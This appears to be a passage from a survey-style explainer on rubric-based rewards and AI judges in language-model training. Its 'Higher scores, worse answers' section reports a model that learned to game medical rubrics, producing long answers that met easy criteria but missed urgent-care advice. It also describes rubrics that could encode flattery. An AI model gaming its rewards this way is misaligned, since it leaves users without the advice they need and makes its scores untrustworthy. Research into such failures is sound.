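r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. If the three moon-landing criteria have these weights in order, the rocket story scores 1. The drier account meets only the second criterion and scores 0.7/2.0, or 0.35.

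Scoring answers against a rubric corrects one weakness of pairwise comparisons, in which a rater may prefer the friendlier of two wrong answers. Two answers that name Lyon as the capital of France would both fail an accuracy criterion. Developers can also see which criteria an answer failed.

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, working from reference answers. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average for that prompt.

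To compare sources of criteria, the researchers trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. In the rubric versions shown here, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall grade, which generally worked better than adding up the criteria's weights.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
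|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall grade, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's grade after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Criteria written by a model that had been shown a good answer did about as well as criteria written by people. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

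The test suited models trained on rubrics, because it also graded answers by rubric. But training on science rubrics also raised scores on multiple-choice questions, by up to 7% compared with training on a judge's overall grade. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a mixture of rubrics and verifiable rewards did better than either alone.

### Who writes the criteria

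Experts can write or check the criteria, as they did for more than 1,600 prompts in Meta's *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (2025). For larger sets of prompts, developers usually have a language model write the criteria, and some train a model specifically for this task.

Training a rubric-writing model on human comparisons can bring a general panel's taste back into the rubrics. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns to write rubrics from human comparisons of supportive replies. The model earns a higher reward when its criteria favour the reply that people preferred. If those people liked flattery, a criterion such as "validates the user's view" would earn a high reward, and the rubric would contain their bias as a reasonable-sounding rule.

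Further training can also make a model's criteria vaguer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared a model's rubrics with experts' before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model's rubrics tended to replace strict requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy. Judges were less accurate when a general quality decided the comparison.

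### Higher scores, worse answers

A model can raise its rubric score by meeting the easy criteria even if it misses the most important one. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The rubric has one essential criterion, explaining when to seek urgent care, and four optional ones, such as a reminder about fluids. With the weights above, an answer that meets only the optional criteria scores 1.2/2.2, or 55%, while one that only explains when to seek urgent care scores 45%.

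*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a model learned to exploit this loophole during training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on medical rubrics and scored on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each prompt, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

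| Version of the model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, scored in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

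After training, the model wrote answers four times as long. Its reply about the baby's fever ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so length alone does not explain the decline. A stronger KL penalty helped only when it kept the model from learning much.

Changing how the criteria combine helped more. In an all-or-nothing group, an answer gets no credit for a reminder about fluids unless it also gets the urgent advice right. The last version in the table adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Even so, appropriateness stayed well below its starting level, because an answer can still make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

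*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and blamed rubrics that failed to mention important faults. Both explanations are plausible. Developers can add the missing faults to a rubric, but they would also have to keep easy criteria from outweighing them.

In creative and other writing, adding up the criteria had the opposite effect. Appropriateness rose by 16 points, and two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every pair. The paper does not establish why. However, all these scores came from AI judges, and there is good reason to doubt their taste in prose.

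### Written principles and AI judges

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made AI feedback well known. The company wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, and used it in two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answers against a principle, and rewrote them. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

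In that work, people still judged helpfulness, but AI feedback replaced their judgments of harmlessness. Raters had less unpleasant text to read, and Anthropic could revise a principle without hiring a new panel. But a few people at the company had chosen the principles.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution as the general starting point for rubrics. A principle such as "be considerate" might become "don't give advice" in a rubric for a condolence letter and "mention the missing costs gently" in one for a business plan.

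On some tasks, AI judges do as well as people without special training. RAND, a research institute, tested models that grade open-ended answers by rubric and reported average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. The best model matched or beat a small pilot group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost.

AI judges can still be wrong in the same direction every time. The habits of 40 raters partly cancel out, but a single AI judge applies the same habits to every answer, so asking it again doesn't provide an independent opinion. Many of those habits also resemble raters' biases, since AI judges learn from human text and often from human comparisons. As earlier sections described, AI judges favoured lists, bold text and answers like their own. They can also favour whichever answer comes first, so careful researchers show each pair in both orders.

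AI judges' taste in prose can be almost the reverse of a reader's. In *on slop 1*, an essay on LessWrong, a writer had a model produce five versions of a paragraph and an AI judge choose the best. The winner was worse than the original. The writer then compared human passages with a model's rewrites in a blind test and preferred the human version 90% of the time, while the AI judge preferred it 5% of the time.

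That is one person's taste, but there is other evidence for the same conclusion. *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) had people mark passages with the faults that make text seem like "slop", the common name for low-quality machine writing. Capable reasoning models could not reliably find the same passages.

### Meta's rubrics fitted to expert writing

In September 2026, researchers at Meta published a method for correcting AI judges' taste by fitting rubrics to expert writing. One of them, Jason Weston, announced it by writing "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)" (Novaknown, *A Potential Solution to AI Slop*, 2026). Li, Jin and colleagues published the full account in October in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026).

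To measure the problem, the researchers first removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from well-written computer science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of about the same length and also served as judges. The judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

Standard rubrics designed by GPT-5.6 made matters worse, because the machine-written section then scored higher than the human-written one every time. The rubrics listed a paper's claims, methods and results, so a section gained points for retelling the whole paper, and the human author lost points for leaving out details that belonged elsewhere.

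Li, Jin and colleagues assumed that the originals were better than the replacements, and did not ask human readers to compare them. The assumption is reasonable for carefully chosen papers, but the result depends on whose taste is used as the standard. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay judges did not share the experts' preference for human prose, so a lay panel might have agreed with Meta's AI judges more than Meta's researchers would expect.

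To fit the rubrics, the researchers started with instructions that tell a model how to write criteria for a given paper. Another model repeatedly revised these instructions to raise the scores of human-written sections relative to machine-written ones. The researchers used eight papers for the revisions and five others to check whether the result carried over. On those five, the machine-written sections scored 4.2 points higher under the original instructions. After five revisions, the human-written sections scored 2.8 points higher. The new criteria rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

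Rewarding a rubric for favouring human text could lead it to detect superficial signs of machine writing. The researchers told the revising model to avoid this, and one of their checks suggests it mostly did. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for papers classed as well written, but only 0.37 for those classed as badly written. If the rubrics had merely recognised human authorship, writing quality should have mattered less.

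### What happened after training

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to write sections that scored well. After the first round, they fitted a second set of rubrics to the model's remaining faults and trained it on both sets. They fitted a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 graded the final results on a scale where the human originals score 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
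|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Li, Jin and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained Qwen model first with 9.6, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. The lead comes from the first set of rubrics, which Qwen had trained on and Claude had not. They tie on the third set, which neither had trained on. Qwen's result is still impressive for a fairly small model that scored 8.4 before training.

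The second column shows how narrow a fitted rubric can be. All four models score above the human originals on the second rubrics, probably because the researchers designed them to catch the faults of one particular model. After its first round of training, that model scored 11.0 on the first rubrics but only 7.0 on the second, well below the untrained model's 10.4, because training had taught it new faults that the first rubrics missed.

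Results varied by type of writing. When the task was to continue stories by authors such as Nobel and Pulitzer winners, one round of training raised Qwen's score from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the next best model. For Wikipedia sections, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers partly blame the AI judge used in training, which was too weak to recognise the better writing.

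Training also changed the story model's style. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors, and it used semicolons about 60% more often than they did. The researchers then added a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and paragraphs. The average sentence fell to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the score did not reflect a difference that many readers would notice at once.

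### The 38 human judgments

The researchers made the only human judgments of the finished models, 38 in all. In blind comparisons of sections written for their own papers, they preferred the trained Qwen model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18. For stories, they preferred it 19 times out of 20. They complained that the untrained model relied on clichéd similes, such as air that hung over a table "like a warm cloth".

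The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since two equally good models would produce a split as one-sided as 16 to 2 less than once in 700 tries. The choice of judges is a bigger concern. The authors were well qualified because they knew exactly what a section of their paper should contain, but they had also designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They might have recognised their own model's style, or valued the qualities they had trained it to show.

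The comparison was also easy to win. Training improved a model that had started out writing poorly, but the comparison didn't test whether readers would prefer the result to a stronger model's writing or an expert's. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's test of models fine-tuned on authors' books was much harder, because trained writers were both the competition and the judges. The obvious next step for Meta would be to run a similar test with outside readers and check whether readers tire of the long sentences.

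### Experts' choices and their reasons

A reward model can learn from experts' judgments instead of their finished work. For *Rewarding Creativity*, a January 2026 paper from Alibaba, Li, Lei and colleagues had professional screenwriters make more than 4,000 comparisons of story continuations. They wanted a reward model that would write an analysis of plot, character and originality before choosing the better continuation.

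The screenwriters had recorded only their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain them. Gemini analysed each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept an explanation only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice. About 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third. A judge choosing at random would have matched the screenwriter's choice both times on a quarter of the pairs, so Gemini predicted the screenwriters' preferences rather poorly. The researchers used the remaining human choices for reinforcement learning, and added pairs on which several leading language models agreed.

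The reward model agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time, which is within the usual range for two human raters. That may be close to the best possible, depending on how often screenwriters agree with one another about such stories. Gemini's explanations of the screenwriters' choices are harder to trust than the choices themselves. A screenwriter might have preferred a scene for its silence while Gemini attributed the choice to "emotional engagement", and the reward model would have learned Gemini's explanation.

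*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) compared AI judges' reasons with those given by human raters. The raters, who worked on HelpSteer3, had explained their choices in writing. GPT-5 split these explanations into separate points, and another model checked how many of those points an AI judge had also made. Each judge could list five reasons, and one broad reason could not count as a match for several human ones.

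In one case, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human rater noted that one answer exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters and flagged the missing name. The smaller o3-mini picked the same winner but made none of the rater's four points, citing instead the winning answer's emojis and its label, "Under 100 Characters".

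Across 19 models, even the best judges recovered only about 40% of the points human raters made. Their other reasons may still be valid, since a judge can notice a real fault that the rater didn't mention, and two people would also explain the same choice somewhat differently. The comparison between judges is more informative, because o3-mini chose winners about as accurately as o3 but matched human reasons only about half as well.

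Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained a judge by multiplying two rewards, one for the correct verdict and one for matching the human reasons, so a correct verdict with bad reasons received little or no reward. The share of points from the human reasons that the judge recovered rose to 37%, compared with 25% when they rewarded verdicts alone. When they used the judge to train a policy, the policy's creative writing improved by 7% on an automatic test.

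Collecting reasons has drawbacks besides the time it takes raters. The researchers had three people annotate each of 350 creative-writing examples and dropped the 143 on which they disagreed, so the test covers only the clearer cases. Reasons also favour qualities that people can name, and Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria missed much of what made readers upvote a story.

Training on professional writers' edits, described earlier, avoids some of this difficulty. According to *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), reward models trained this way judged writing better than GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A model was also trained on the same edits to find weak passages and suggest replacements.

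### Taste in research

Experts also use taste to decide which research is worth doing, and AI judges are not yet good at predicting those choices. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

The best model's 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 correct choices, where guessing would yield 46. A guesser would do that well about once in 25 attempts, so the score is fairly weak evidence that the model had any skill. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

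The same generation of models was proving difficult theorems, so a model can evidently have strong general ability without sharing experts' taste. A proof checker can verify a model's proof, but nobody can verify a proposal in the same way before doing the research. The experts may also be wrong about some proposals. Agreement with them measures whether a model shares their judgment, and only the finished research could show whether that judgment was good.

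### Predicting how people would split

Most AI judges name one winner, even when people would be divided. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges, called autoraters, to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. This could preserve some of the disagreement that a single label discards.

One of their methods needs only one person's choice for each pair. The autorater states a probability p that a person would prefer answer B, and receives this reward:

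reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the person chose B and 0 if they chose A. Suppose 70% of people prefer B. An autorater that always predicts 100% for B scores 0.70 on average, while one that always predicts 70% scores 0.79, the highest average possible. So the best prediction is the actual split, even though no single example shows it.

Labeling 50,000 pairs once each produced a better autorater than labeling 5,000 pairs ten times each. This suggests that a fixed labeling budget is better spent on more varied prompts than on more labels per pair.

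The trained autorater's predictions were still rough. On 1,000 test pairs, a nine-billion-parameter model's typical error was about 33 percentage points with careful prompting and 28 after training. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence with a single number, which takes much less compute than training, reduced the error to 29. Training improved the verdicts more, raising agreement with the majority from 79% to 87%.

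The labels for this training also came from simulated people. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced them while playing randomly chosen characters, so the autorater learned how opinions vary among Gemini's simulated characters. On PandaLM, a separate set of human judgments, the autorater's choices matched people's 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4's did. But this test measured only whether it picked the preferred answer, and a judge can do that well while badly misjudging how divided people are.

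Even with an accurate prediction of how raters will split, the developer has to decide what the model should do with it. If the developer converts a 60 to 40 split into a single score and trains the model on it with a weak KL penalty, the model will use the majority's style nearly every time.
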